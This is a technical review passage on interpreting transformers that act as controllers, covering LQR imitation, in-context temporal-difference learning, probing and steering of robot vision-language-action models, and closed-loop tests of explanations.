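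*Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) studies a network that imitates a predictive controller for a nuclear power plant, measuring how strongly the action responds to each internal component. A few quantities, mainly the boron concentration and some fast-changing variables, accounted for most of the output. This comes closer to showing what the network uses than a probe would. However, the network was designed to keep slow and fast variables separate, so part of the structure found was built in.

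A transformer can also be trained to output the gains themselves. *Quattro* (2025) uses a transformer to speed up iterative LQR, a method for nonlinear plants that repeatedly linearises the dynamics and calculates a sequence of gains backwards in time. An exact solver computes the last gains in the sequence, and the transformer predicts the earlier ones. Researchers can compare each predicted gain directly with the exact one, but this doesn't show how the transformer computes its predictions.

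### Tests that a known expert makes possible

The simplest test uses only the network's inputs and outputs. A researcher changes one state in the window, leaves the others alone and measures how much the action changes. LQR responds only to the current state, but a network trained on clean data need not. On the expert's runs with the numerical plant, −0.794 x(t) and −0.322 x(t−1) are equal. The second rule also stabilises the plant, but deviations from the expert's path shrink only to 0.794 of their size per step, instead of 0.406. Measuring the responses to x(t) and x(t−1) separately would show which rule the network follows.

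Probing the cart-pole network for physical parameters would test the argument about mass. At the end of the uncontrolled motion, the network's activations can encode the pole's length and the ratio of the masses, but nothing about the overall mass beyond what the ratio and the training range imply. The overall mass should become decodable only after the first pushes. If a probe appeared to decode it earlier, the experiment would have a flaw.

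Tracking the network's internal estimate over time would also help show whether it identifies the system or relies on a default. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) gives an example, using a robot that handles bars whose centre of mass it doesn't know. A linear probe on the policy's internal estimate gave similar positions for every bar at the first attempt, and over later attempts the positions moved apart towards their true values. A cart-pole network that relied only on its default would show no such change.

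Even if a probe can recover the plant's parameters, the cart-pole network might use them only to predict the next state, since it was trained to predict motion as well as choose actions. To test whether the parameters affect the action, a researcher could replace the encoded values with those of another plant. In a policy that controls a range of scalar plants, replacing A = 1.2 with A = 1.0 should change the LQR gain from 0.794 to 0.618. With the state held at 1, the action should therefore change from −0.794 to −0.618.

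*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a successful edit of this kind in transformers that infer which of several tasks they are performing. Replacing the part of the activations that represented the task moved the outputs most of the way to the predictions for the new mixture of tasks. In one experiment, the edit reduced the discrepancy from those predictions from 0.23 to 0.06. Edits within the same subspace that assigned directions to the wrong tasks left it between 0.14 and 0.20. A test on a controller also needs a comparison with incorrect edits, because almost any large edit will change the action. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) calls for comparisons with random edits, edits towards the wrong target and no edit at all.

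The cart-pole expert's two modes allow an especially clear test of whether the network's mode prediction affects its action. When the pole is motionless and leaning slightly from upright, the swing-up law gives zero force because q is zero, while LQR pushes the cart to catch the pole. Changing the network's internal mode signal from LQR to swing-up should therefore eliminate the push. A researcher could first try changing the mode recorded in the context, which requires no access to the activations. If neither change affected the push, the network would probably be choosing between the two laws directly from the angle and speed, without using its mode prediction.

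## Transformers that improve a policy from experience in context

A controller whose context records how well its past actions worked can improve without copying an expert or identifying the plant. Learning from such records is called reinforcement learning, or in-context reinforcement learning when a transformer does it with fixed weights. For some small networks, researchers have derived weights that carry out a known learning rule, then obtained almost the same weights by training. A larger network trained to navigate mazes works differently.

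### Learning from rewards

After each action the controller receives a reward, which in control is usually the negative of the cost. The value of an action in a given state is the expected total reward after taking it, with each successive reward discounted by another factor of γ. A policy, as reinforcement learning calls a feedback law, can choose the action with the highest value.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates value estimates from single steps. Suppose the estimated value of an action is 1. The action earns a reward of 0.6, and the estimated value of the next action is 2. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the new target for the estimate is 0.6 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.6. The TD error is the target minus the old estimate, 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. A step size of 0.2 raises the estimate to 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.12. This rule is called SARSA, after the state, action, reward, next state and next action that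 it uses.

Actor-critic methods store the policy separately from the value estimates. The critic estimates the value of each state and supplies the TD error. The actor makes the action just taken more likely if the error was positive and less likely if it was negative.

With too many states to list, the learner represents a value as a weighted sum w·φ, where the features φ describe the state and action. Over n steps of experience, SARSA then changes the weights by

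w ← w + (α/n) Σ δ φ, with δ = r + γ w·φ′ − w·φ,

where α is the step size, r the reward and φ′ the features of the next state and action.

### A SARSA update in one attention block

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, prove that a single head of linear attention can perform this update exactly. Each token holds φ, γφ′ and r for one step of experience, and a last token holds the number 1 and the current weights w. Two blocks of the network's matrices do all the work:

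| Block | Derived entries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key | −1 for φ, +1 for γφ′, +1 for r | The attention score is the TD error δ |
| Value | α for φ, 0 for γφ′ and r | The value vector is αφ |

In the example above, let φ = (1, 0), φ′ = (0, 1) and w = (1, 2). The token is (1, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.6), and the query-key block turns the last token into (−1, −2, 1, 2, 1). The dot product of these two vectors is the attention score, which equals the TD error, 0.6. Multiplying this score by the value vector (0.2, 0) gives (0.12, 0), and the residual path adds the result to w to give (1.12, 2). For actor-critic, the same score multiplies two sets of value entries, one for the critic and one for the actor.

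Liang and Lai then trained the block on random decision problems with nine states and four actions, using the ordinary algorithm's update as the target. The two important blocks of weights started from small random numbers, and the others started at zero. The cosine similarity between a learned block of weights and the derived one is 1 when they are proportional, which is enough because doubling one block and halving the other leaves the output unchanged.

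| Training problems | SARSA: cosines (query-key / value) | SARSA: return | Actor-critic: cosines (query-key / value) | Actor-critic: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.411 / 0.856 | 0.30 | 0.571 / 0.934 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.980 / 0.964 | 0.37 | 0.973 / 0.988 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 / 0.993 | 0.40 | 0.993 / 0.995 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.41 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.39 |
| Ordinary algorithm | | 0.42 | | 0.39 |

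The returns are average discounted rewards on 100 unseen problems. In these closed-loop tests, the network's updated weights determined the next 20 actions, and the results of those actions became its next context. The SARSA network made 100 such updates and the actor-critic network made 3,000.

The final cosine of 1.000 is less surprising than it looks, because only two blocks were trainable and, on sufficiently varied data, there is essentially one way for them to reproduce the target exactly, apart from the rescaling. The experiment does show that training finds this solution from a random start, whereas the convergence proof covers only starting points close to the solution.

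The cosine can also be high despite important errors. After 500 problems, both actor-critic cosines were above 0.97, but the return was less than half the ordinary algorithm's. The critic's entries dominate the value block because its step size was four times the actor's. By our calculation, a network that updated the critic correctly and never changed the policy would score 0.89 on that block. A network with the wrong overall step size could score 1.000 on both blocks, so it is necessary to check the returns as well.

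A test on a 3 × 3 grid with a penalty in the central square gave better evidence that the network had learned a general rule. The SARSA network had never trained on a grid, but with its weights frozen it learned a route that took 4.56 steps on average, the same as the ordinary algorithm. The best possible average was 4.50, and random actions took 52.84.

In all of these tests, however, the network was only the controller's learning rule. Ordinary code computed the features and used the weights that the network returned to choose the actions.

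### Changes that break the match

The SARSA network failed when softmax attention replaced linear attention. Its return was 0.110 with one softmax head and 0.136 with two, compared with 0.403 for the ordinary algorithm in the same test. TD errors can be negative and should all approach zero as the estimates improve, but softmax weights can do neither. Attention based on ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, reached 0.219 with one head and 0.402 with two. The second head can supply the missing negative scores, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

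The actor-critic network also depended on input tokens that already contained the direction in which to change the policy. This direction is the chosen action's features minus the average of all actions' features, with each action weighted by its probability under the current policy. When Liang and Lai supplied only the chosen action's features, the return stalled at about 0.32, even after 15,000 training problems. The critic's learned update remained exact, but the actor's was much weaker. The network could not compute the average because the other actions' features were not in its input.

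### Temporal-difference learning without a teacher

Liang and Lai's training targets already contained the algorithm, while an earlier study left more for the network to learn. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) trained a linear-attention network to predict the value of a state under a fixed policy. Training used TD errors, but nothing required the network to compute them from its context. After training on 4,000 random versions of a standard test problem, a three-layer network had weights that closely matched a construction in which each layer performs one TD update.

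The same architecture can also represent the residual gradient method, an alternative to TD learning, but training did not produce it. Nor did training produce TD learning when every task had the same transition probabilities or the same features. Wang and colleagues proved, for one layer, that if the weights are in a family that includes TD solutions, the average training step keeps them there. They did not prove that training reaches this family. Their networks evaluate a policy but do not improve it.

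*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction that uses softmax attention. The attention scores measure how similar two states are, and the value vectors carry the temporal-difference (TD) errors. Liang and Lai's construction instead puts the TD errors in the scores, where softmax cannot represent them. In the softmax construction, each layer changes a state's estimated value by a weighted average of the TD errors in the context, with more weight on those from similar states. Training produced weights with the predicted pattern, although the researchers had fixed some entries and built in the step that passes a value back to the preceding time step.

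The network in Mo, Zhao and Kong's *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) performs Q-learning, which updates an estimate using the best available next action instead of the one actually taken, so it can learn from data collected by a poor policy. A softmax layer averages over the candidate actions' values, favouring the higher ones, and a linear layer performs the update. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, the average is 1.73 at a temperature of 1 and 1.99 at a temperature of 0.2. Lowering the temperature brings the average closer to the maximum but makes training harder. In the worst case near the solution, the number of training steps grows with the inverse fifth power of the temperature, so lowering it from 1 to 0.2 would multiply the steps by about 3,000. The predicted structure emerged in training here too, with a fixed mask determining which tokens could attend to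 which.

These results show that learned weights also agree with derived weights when the model uses softmax, but only for designs that use it to average or to choose. None of them shows that an ordinary multilayer transformer with MLPs would learn the same rule.

### Continuous plants

Liang and Lai also trained their SARSA block on MountainCar, in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The car's position and velocity are continuous, and engine force and gravity varied between tasks. The network received 36 features computed from the position, velocity and chosen action. After 10,000 tasks, the cosine similarities between the trained and derived weights were 1.000 and 0.997. The derived weights are the same for any features, so the experiment mainly shows that training still finds them when the features overlap smoothly. Liang and Lai report the weights and training loss for this task,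 but not whether the car reached its goal.

The numerical plant shows what value learning could achieve in continuous control. Without noise, taking action u in state x and following LQR afterwards costs

3.81x² + 4.69xu + 2.95u².

The features x², xu and u² are therefore enough to represent the value exactly, and minimising it over u gives u = −0.794x. A network that learned the three coefficients from experience would have the LQR gain without estimating A or B separately.

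Learning them with the derived block would be harder. The convergence proof assumes bounded features, but these features grow with the square of the state. At x = 2 under the LQR action, a step size of 0.2 would change the estimate by about 6.5 times the TD error, so learning could easily become unstable. The MountainCar features avoid this problem because Liang and Lai scale them to a fixed length. With only partial measurements, the features would also have to include an estimate of the state or enough past measurements to replace one.

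Xie and colleagues prove convergence for softmax attention only when the set of states is finite and every state appears in the context. The proof also requires attention to put more than (1 + γ)/2 of its weight on earlier visits to the same state, which is 75% for γ = 0.5 and 99.5% for γ = 0.99. A continuous plant almost never returns to exactly the same state, so its controller would have to learn from nearby states, which the proof does not cover.

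### A planning transformer that stores intermediate results

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer softmax transformer to output the best action directly. Its context was a record of mostly random exploration, with one memory token per step, followed by a query token for the current state. The tasks were 5 × 5 grids and branching mazes with up to 127 positions. The goal and the vectors encoding the positions changed from task to task. On the grids, the network performed almost as well as possible after encountering the reward once. Q-learning did worse even after training to convergence on the same record.

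Fang and Rajan tested for the two standard kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-free methods learn values without representing how actions change the state, while model-based methods use such a representation to plan.

Linear probes on the query token were used to look for values. On the grids, the probes predicted the value well, but they predicted a version based on straight-line distance to the goal even better. The agent cannot move diagonally, so opposite corners are eight moves apart but only 5.7 units in a straight line. The probes were therefore probably detecting the agent's position. In the branching mazes, the probes recovered values only within two or three steps of the goal, so those values could not guide decisions made further away.

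Fang and Rajan used gradients to measure how much each memory token influenced the chosen action. Tokens near the current state and the goal had the most influence, and those in between had little. Blocking the query token's attention to intermediate states also did not impair the model's decisions. Both results are evidence against planning, which would require retrieving the transitions between the current state and the goal.

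The network instead seems to store intermediate results in the memory tokens. On the grids, probes could decode the position and the angle to the goal from these tokens. Blocking the second layer's attention to tokens near the current state or the goal made decisions worse. This suggests that the network compares the two positions in that layer and moves in the resulting direction, which would also explain how it found shortcuts through squares it had never visited.

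In the full 127-position maze, the best action is to move back towards the root everywhere except at the six branching points on the path from the root to the goal. Probes could decode whether a memory token recorded a step on that path. They could do so first for steps near the goal and steps far from it, then for the steps in between, as if the network were joining up the path. The model still chose correctly when the query token in the last layer could attend only to records of the current position. Its choices got worse when the query token could attend only to those records that were off the path.

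This last comparison does not isolate the effect of the stored label. Records on the path also differ from those off it in the actions they contain, and the query token still carries information from earlier layers. Changing the label while leaving the recorded step unchanged would be a more direct test.

Fang and Rajan conclude that the strategy is neither model-free nor model-based in the standard sense. But joining transitions backwards from the goal is a form of planning. The network would have to do this without knowing the current state, because the memory tokens cannot attend to the query token. The tests are good evidence against planning a route at the moment of decision, but they do not rule out planning in advance.

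### Why the mechanisms differ

Liang and Lai's block had little opportunity to learn anything but the algorithm in its targets. Fang and Rajan's network had more layers, and its targets specified only the right action, so it could learn any method that found that action. Their tasks also made shortcuts useful, because every grid had the same geometry and the same default action was usually right in the branching mazes. Random decision problems have no such common structure. Wang and colleagues found that TD learning failed to emerge when the transitions or features were fixed, which also suggests that the variety of tasks matters.

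Size alone is unlikely to be the reason. Fang and Rajan found the same concentration of influence near the current state and the goal in a six-layer network. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) found signals that closely match TD errors inside Llama 3 70B, a language model trained only to predict text. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into many features that are rarely active together. Interventions on the signals confirmed that the model uses them to compute TD errors and action values.

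The training objective can also change which strategy a network learns. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, trained transformers to choose which evidence to gather before answering a question, and different rewards produced different decision rules. To identify a rule, they compared the network's choices with those of known algorithms on histories where the algorithms choose differently. They caution that the closest match does not identify a unique internal algorithm.

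No study has varied the architecture, targets and tasks separately. A useful first experiment would train Fang and Rajan's network on Liang and Lai's random problems, still with the best action as the target. If TD errors then appeared in its activations, the regular layout of the mazes would most likely explain why the original network lacked them.

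## What has been found inside transformers that drive robots

Nobody can write down the optimal action for a robot that walks or picks up objects, so researchers search its controller for everyday concepts such as terrain, speed or "up" rather than a specific number such as 0.794. The evidence ranges from correlations, the weakest kind, through ablations to edits that change how the robot moves.

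### Neurons in a walking humanoid

Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to walk with Digit, a humanoid robot 1.6 metres tall. The network receives recent measurements of the robot's body and its past actions, but no camera images. In one test, the robot walked from flat ground down a slope and back onto flat ground. It took small steps on the slope without being programmed to.

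The researchers recorded the 192 activations of the last layer. Some neurons had a high amplitude on flat ground and a low one on the slope, in line with the gait. Others had higher values on flat ground. When the researchers projected the activations onto two dimensions, the points formed clusters that matched the terrain. In another test, the average activation spiked when the robot's foot caught on a step.

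Radosavovic and colleagues suggest that the network captures properties of the terrain and implicitly detects a trapped foot. But the last layer comes just before the action, and the robot's gait changed with the terrain, so its activations had to change too. A trapped foot also changes the measurements in the input. Clustering the raw inputs and the actions in the same way would show whether the hidden layer adds anything to them. It is also easy to find a few neurons among 192 whose activity follows the sections of a course that has only three. The analysis is correlational, so it doesn't show that the controller uses any of these signals.

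### Heads that attend to the current state

A decision transformer learns from recorded runs to choose actions that should earn a requested total reward. Its context has three tokens for each time step: the return-to-go (the reward still to be earned), the state and the action. When a user requests a high return, the model should choose actions like those in the better runs.

An early example of ablation in a control transformer comes from an informal 2023 circuit analysis of a one-layer model that moved an agent around a grid with moving obstacles. With a requested return of −1, the agent should stay out of the goal square, but removing one of the model's two attention heads made it enter from above. Removing the other head made the agent hit obstacles when the requested return was high.

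Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied decision transformers initialized with the weights of GPT-2, a language model. To measure an attention head's importance, they replaced its output with zeros and recorded how much the predicted action changed. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a few heads in the first layer mattered much more than the others.

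These heads share a pattern in their weights. The attention score between tokens i and j is

score(i, j) = eᵢ M eⱼᵀ,

where e is a token's vector and M combines the head's query and key matrices. Zhao and colleagues call a head a Markov head if the diagonal entries of M are all positive and, on average, more than eight times as large as the absolute values of the others. Such a matrix behaves roughly like a multiple of the identity, so the score is close to an ordinary dot product. For random vectors with 64 entries of variance 1, the dot product of a vector with itself is about 64, while the dot product of two different vectors is around zero, give or take 8. Each token therefore attends mainly to itself. The network reads the next action from the newest token, which holds the current state.

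Softmax depends on differences between scores, so the ratio alone does not guarantee that attention concentrates on the newest token. Scores of 8 and 1 give the first token about 1,100 times the weight of the second, but scores of 0.08 and 0.01 give almost equal weights. The attention maps do show this concentration, even before any training on robot data.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning preserves Markov heads, but only for a limited number of steps. With the learning rate and gradients they report, a weight entry of typical size would need on the order of 100 million steps to change by its own size. The theorem mostly reflects how little fine-tuning changes these weights, so their remark that the heads can never change overstates the result.

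Attending to the current state suits Hopper, as it would LQR, because Hopper's state includes velocities. On a maze task where older information matters, the GPT-2 models did worse than decision transformers trained from scratch. However, a head that attends only to its own token adds no information that the residual stream at that position lacks. It acts much like another linear layer, and the ablation shows that this layer affects the action, but not what it computes.

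*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues from first principles that most of the Decision Transformer's return tokens are redundant. If the last three returns-to-go are 10, 7 and 5, the robot has earned rewards of 3 and 2 and should now earn 5 more. The older tokens add only past rewards, which the standard formula for updating a belief about the hidden state doesn't use. The redesigned network leaves return tokens out of the attention layers and uses the latest return to rescale the final activations. It outperformed the original Decision Transformer on standard locomotion tasks.

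The argument assumes that rewards carry no information beyond the observations. If a robot were rewarded for speed but could not measure it, past rewards would be useful. The experiments also suggest that redundancy was not the main problem. Blocking attention to the older return tokens alone, with the original design otherwise unchanged, improved performance slightly but left it well below that of the redesigned network, so most of the gain must come from the new way of supplying the latest return.

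### Steering by the words a neuron promotes

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They start from a network trained on images and text, then learn from robot demonstrations. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for traces of the language training that affect movement. They used the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron:

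MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Only the activations a depend on the input; the vectors w are fixed. Each w lies in the same space as the network's final output, so one can compute which words it would make more likely. Without using any robot data, the researchers grouped neurons whose top words related to a concept such as "fast" or "up". To steer the robot, they set every activation in a group to the same constant and let the rest of the network run normally.

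In simulation, they steered OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on ten long tasks. Editing the "fast" neurons made the robot's hand move 28% further on average than editing the "slow" neurons. This figure compares the two edits with each other, not with the unsteered model. In another test, editing "up" neurons in all layers gave an average displacement of 0.098, compared with 0.086 for late layers only and 0.007 for early layers only. This displacement is along the y axis, but other work in the same simulator uses z for height, so it may not measure upward motion.

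The tests on a physical arm used a smaller model, π0-FAST, fine-tuned on demonstrations that varied in height or speed but weren't labelled for either. Activating the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths over ten runs, and activating the "slow" neurons produced the slowest predicted movements. Activating the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. In the speed test, the arm always executed the unsteered action while the computer recorded what the steered models would have done, so only the height test shows a closed-loop effect on the physical arm.

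### Steering with a probe

A probe can identify a direction in a model's activations from robot data instead of words. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to activations averaged over all tokens in four models. The hand's position was easy to decode, with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00, and the upcoming actions were harder. OpenVLA received only a single image, but the other models can also receive measurements of the robot's own state, which makes position much easier to decode.

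To steer, the method makes the smallest change that brings the probe's reading into an allowed range. If the reading is too high by an amount g, it shifts the activations by

−g W / ‖W‖²,

where W is the probe's weight vector. With W = (0.3, 0.4) and a reading 0.05 too high, the shift is (−0.06, −0.08). If the reading is already in range, the method does nothing, so the edit responds to what the network is computing at that moment.

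Buurmeijer and colleagues tested this in closed loop on π0.5, a newer model than π0-FAST, and compared it with rewording the instruction and with the word-based neurons of Häon and colleagues.

| Runs with the preferred behaviour | Unsteered | Reworded instruction | Word-based neurons | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle grasped at its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Coffee mug grasped by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
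| Banana chosen over a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl chosen over a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Each percentage in the first row comes from 100 runs, and each in the other rows comes from 50 runs on a physical robot. The probe had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to labelled runs of the same task. Still, the results show that directions associated with the robot's behaviour can also change that behaviour.

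In another test, the robot had to lift an object by less than 10 cm or by more than 20 cm. The probe-based edits worked well again, but so did a simple filter that clipped the robot's commands after they left the network. Meeting such a limit therefore provides little evidence about how the network controls height.

### Features found without labels

Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, and a researcher interprets them afterwards. In early work on robots, Swann and colleagues found that at most one feature in ten was general, and the rest responded to particular episodes or scenes. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, attribute the shortage of general features partly to averaging all the tokens of an image frame before fitting the autoencoder. They fitted theirs to each token separately and named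 the features by a fixed rule. They accepted a name such as "gripper closing next" only if it was correct at least 90% of the time the feature was active, on runs not used to choose the name.

They then held single features at a high value while the robot ran in simulation. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in which the robot moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random vectors of the same size had little effect.

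In π0.5, the same edit moved the arm along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. Editing the feature for +x movement reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ordinary probes for the same decisions had the same problem, so the autoencoder was not the cause.

The numerical plant shows how such a reversal can arise. Under LQG control, the sensor reading from two steps ago has a correlation of −0.39 with the action, because a high reading usually means that the state is still high and needs a downward push. But the reading's weight in the feedback law is +0.244. A probe would therefore associate a high reading with a downward push, even though raising that reading alone would push upwards. The reversal in π0.5 may have another cause, but in both cases a direction that predicts an action well can still be the wrong direction for producing it. *ObserverBench* (2026)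 recommends testing the estimate and the steering direction separately, by varying each while keeping the other fixed.

A standard autoencoder gives each feature one direction, which suits a concept like "gripper closed" better than a position with three coordinates. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) therefore groups directions into blocks of three. One block in π0.5 varied with the hand's x, y and z coordinates over an episode, although the model receives joint angles. Converting joint angles to a hand position requires the arm's geometry, so the network may have learned that geometry. But the position could also come from the camera images, which show the hand, and the researchers did not test whether editing this block changes the robot's movements.

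They did edit features in another model, MolmoAct2. In an open-loop test, changing a single block near the output redirected the predicted reach to a different object. This edit reproduced 99.7% of the effect of copying in activations from a run with that target, compared with 98.2% for a single standard feature. In closed loop, they edited features of the noun in the instruction, and the robot put the other object in the basket in 93% of 60 trials, compared with 75% for standard features. The second edit changes which object the robot targets and leaves control of the arm to the rest of the network.

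A feature active during recovery from failed grasps is more relevant to feedback. The researchers used it to find such moments in the training data of π0.5, then retrained the model without learning from them, which excluded 1.4% of the training tokens. When they manually closed the gripper too early, the retrained model took much longer to reopen it (12.9 seconds instead of 3.1 in the paper's table, but 14.3 instead of 1.9 in its text). This shows which data taught the correction, but not how the network computes it. The cart-pole controllers of Smith and colleagues similarly failed without examples of recovery.

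### Optimal control applied to a network's layers

World action models predict future camera images along with the robot's actions. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) used a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) to make three such models more robust to a turned camera, a shifted gripper or noisy images. They treated the network itself as the system to be controlled, with its layers as the time steps.

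They first recorded activations in favourable and unfavourable conditions, such as clean and noisy images, and computed the differences. A few directions captured most of the variation, so they kept only 64 dimensions. Within these, they approximated each layer by a linear map:

z(l+1) ≈ A(l) z(l) + B(l) u(l)

Here l is the layer, z is the deviation from the desired activation, and u is the edit added at that layer. The cost is the usual zᵀQz + uᵀRu, summed over the layers. If z were one-dimensional, each layer multiplied it by 1.2, and Q and R were both 1, this would be the same system as the plant in the numerical example, and the gain would be 0.794 at layers far from the last one.

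Hong and colleagues tested the linear model by comparing its prediction of a layer's output after a random disturbance with the actual output, and found the two nearly identical. But both outputs contain the same undisturbed activation, so if the disturbance was small, they would be similar even if the model predicted its effect badly. Comparing only the predicted and actual changes in output would be a stricter test.

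The table compares LQR with adding a fixed vector, on simulated household tasks.

| Average success rate | Unsteered | Fixed vector | LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, turned camera | 46% | 49% | 59% |
| Cosmos-Policy, shifted gripper | 61% | 63% | 73% |
| Cosmos-Policy, noisy images | 27% | 67% | 59% |
| DiT4DiT, shifted gripper | 66% | 66% | 72% |
| DiT4DiT, noisy images | 16% | 43% | 49% |
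| LingBot-VA, turned camera | 48% | 41% | 51% |
| LingBot-VA, shifted gripper | 72% | 72% | 75% |
| LingBot-VA, noisy images | 59% | 38% | 56% |

The standard errors are about four or five percentage points, so the improvements for noisy images in the first two models are clear, while the changes under LQR in LingBot-VA could be due to chance. The fixed vector gave the largest average gain, 41 points, but only at a carefully chosen strength.

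The failure on LingBot-VA was predictable from its activations. A linear classifier using three dimensions could separate favourable from unfavourable conditions in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, but mostly not in LingBot-VA. Across tasks and models, steering helped more where the conditions were better separated. Even in Cosmos-Policy, the steering directions transferred only between certain tasks, and Hong and colleagues know of no way to predict which ones without analysing each setting.

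The matrices A and B in this work describe how an edit passes from layer to layer, not how the robot moves. The researchers supplied the LQR law themselves rather than finding it in the network.

### A causal handle is not a feedback law

Holding an "up" feature at a high value may only add a constant to the action. On the numerical plant, this would act like the constant disturbance in the discussion of the internal model principle. It would reliably shift the state at which the plant settles without changing the gain. Someone who knew the plant and the constant could calculate the gain from the size of the shift. The robot studies have no formula for this calculation. They show only that the arm moved lower or slower, which is consistent with many different feedback laws.

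*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct search for dynamics in these models. It used probes to predict from OpenVLA's activations how the model's encoding of the scene would change. The best probes had an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 for 30 steps, better than probes on the encoded input alone. The researchers conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model.

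However, the probes covered only the model's usual tasks, where the robot's next movement largely determines how the scene changes. On the numerical plant under LQR, the state changes each step by −0.594x, or 0.748 times the action, plus noise. A probe could therefore predict this change as well as the noise allows from an activation that holds only the action. To show knowledge of the dynamics, a probe would have to predict the results of actions that the policy would not normally take. Molinari and colleagues did not edit the activations, so their result also does not show that the policy uses the information the probes found.

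*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cautions that a robot can complete its tasks without a general understanding of them. For example, its policy might pick up a bowl by following a familiar path and correcting only large errors.

Researchers can look for a feedback law without knowing the optimal one by using the network's own behaviour as a reference. In a simulator, they could move the hand two centimetres to the left, update the camera images and measurements to match, and record how the next action changes. They could then keep the original inputs and shift the encoded hand position by the same amount. If the network uses this encoding for feedback, the two changes in the action should be similar in size and direction, and repeating the test with other displacements and speeds would measure the gain near that state.

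## Testing an explanation in closed loop

Once a researcher has written down what a controller computes as a rule, they can test it in open loop by applying it to recorded runs and comparing its actions with the network's. A rule can match those actions almost perfectly and still lose control of the plant within a few dozen steps when it runs in the network's place.

### A rule that explains 99% of the actions

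This example has two copies of the numerical plant, each with its own motor and a fully measured state, and one controller that applies the LQR gain of 0.794 to both. The copies do not affect each other, so they are separate modes of the combined plant. The random disturbances have a variance of 1 in the first mode and 0.01 in the second. In each mode, the state variance settles at 1.198 times the disturbance variance, so the two motors' actions have variances of 0.754 and 0.0075.

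An account of this controller that describes the first mode exactly but omits feedback on the second explains 99% of the total action variance, well above the 60–80% that Barez and colleagues give as typical for a circuit. But if the account's actions replace the controller's, nothing corrects the second mode, which grows by 20% at each step. Its typical size is 0.11 at the handover, exceeds that of the first mode after about ten steps and reaches about 1,700 after fifty. The second mode contributed little to the recorded actions only because the controller's corrections kept it small.

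Scoring each motor separately would reveal the problem here, but that is impossible when one motor has to control both modes, as the cart's motor controls both cart and pole. A better explanation can also score lower. A rule with a gain of 0.594 in both modes explains only 94% of the action variance, but it stabilises both modes.

Plants can be misleading in the same way. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* borrows an example from a textbook by Åström and Murray. Given a constant input of 1, the first plant rises towards 100 with a time constant of one second. The second plant has two extra lags of 0.025 seconds and responds almost identically. When the input is instead the target minus the output, the first plant settles near its target, while the second oscillates more and more widely. A third plant is unstable without feedback but behaves almost exactly like the first with it.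 *Control Theory Tutorial* uses such comparisons to show that plants can be similar in open loop but not in closed loop, or the reverse.

### What recorded runs leave out

An explanation of a controller is in effect an imitation of it, so the theory of imitation learning applies. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two errors. On-expert error is the difference between the imitator's actions and the expert's on the expert's runs. Trajectory error is the difference between their states and actions when each controls the plant separately from the same starting state.

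*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's error in execution can grow exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data as runs get longer. If the plant may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can rule this out. Even if the plant is stable, it can happen to any smooth, deterministic imitator. In the proof for stable plants, the learner faces two possible pairs of plant and expert, and the recordings do not show which pair is real. Any rule that imitates the expert well destabilises one of the two plants.

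These are worst-case results, and the proof for stable plants depends on the learner not knowing the plant. A researcher with a simulator is in a better position because they can run the explanation in closed loop and observe the resulting behavior.

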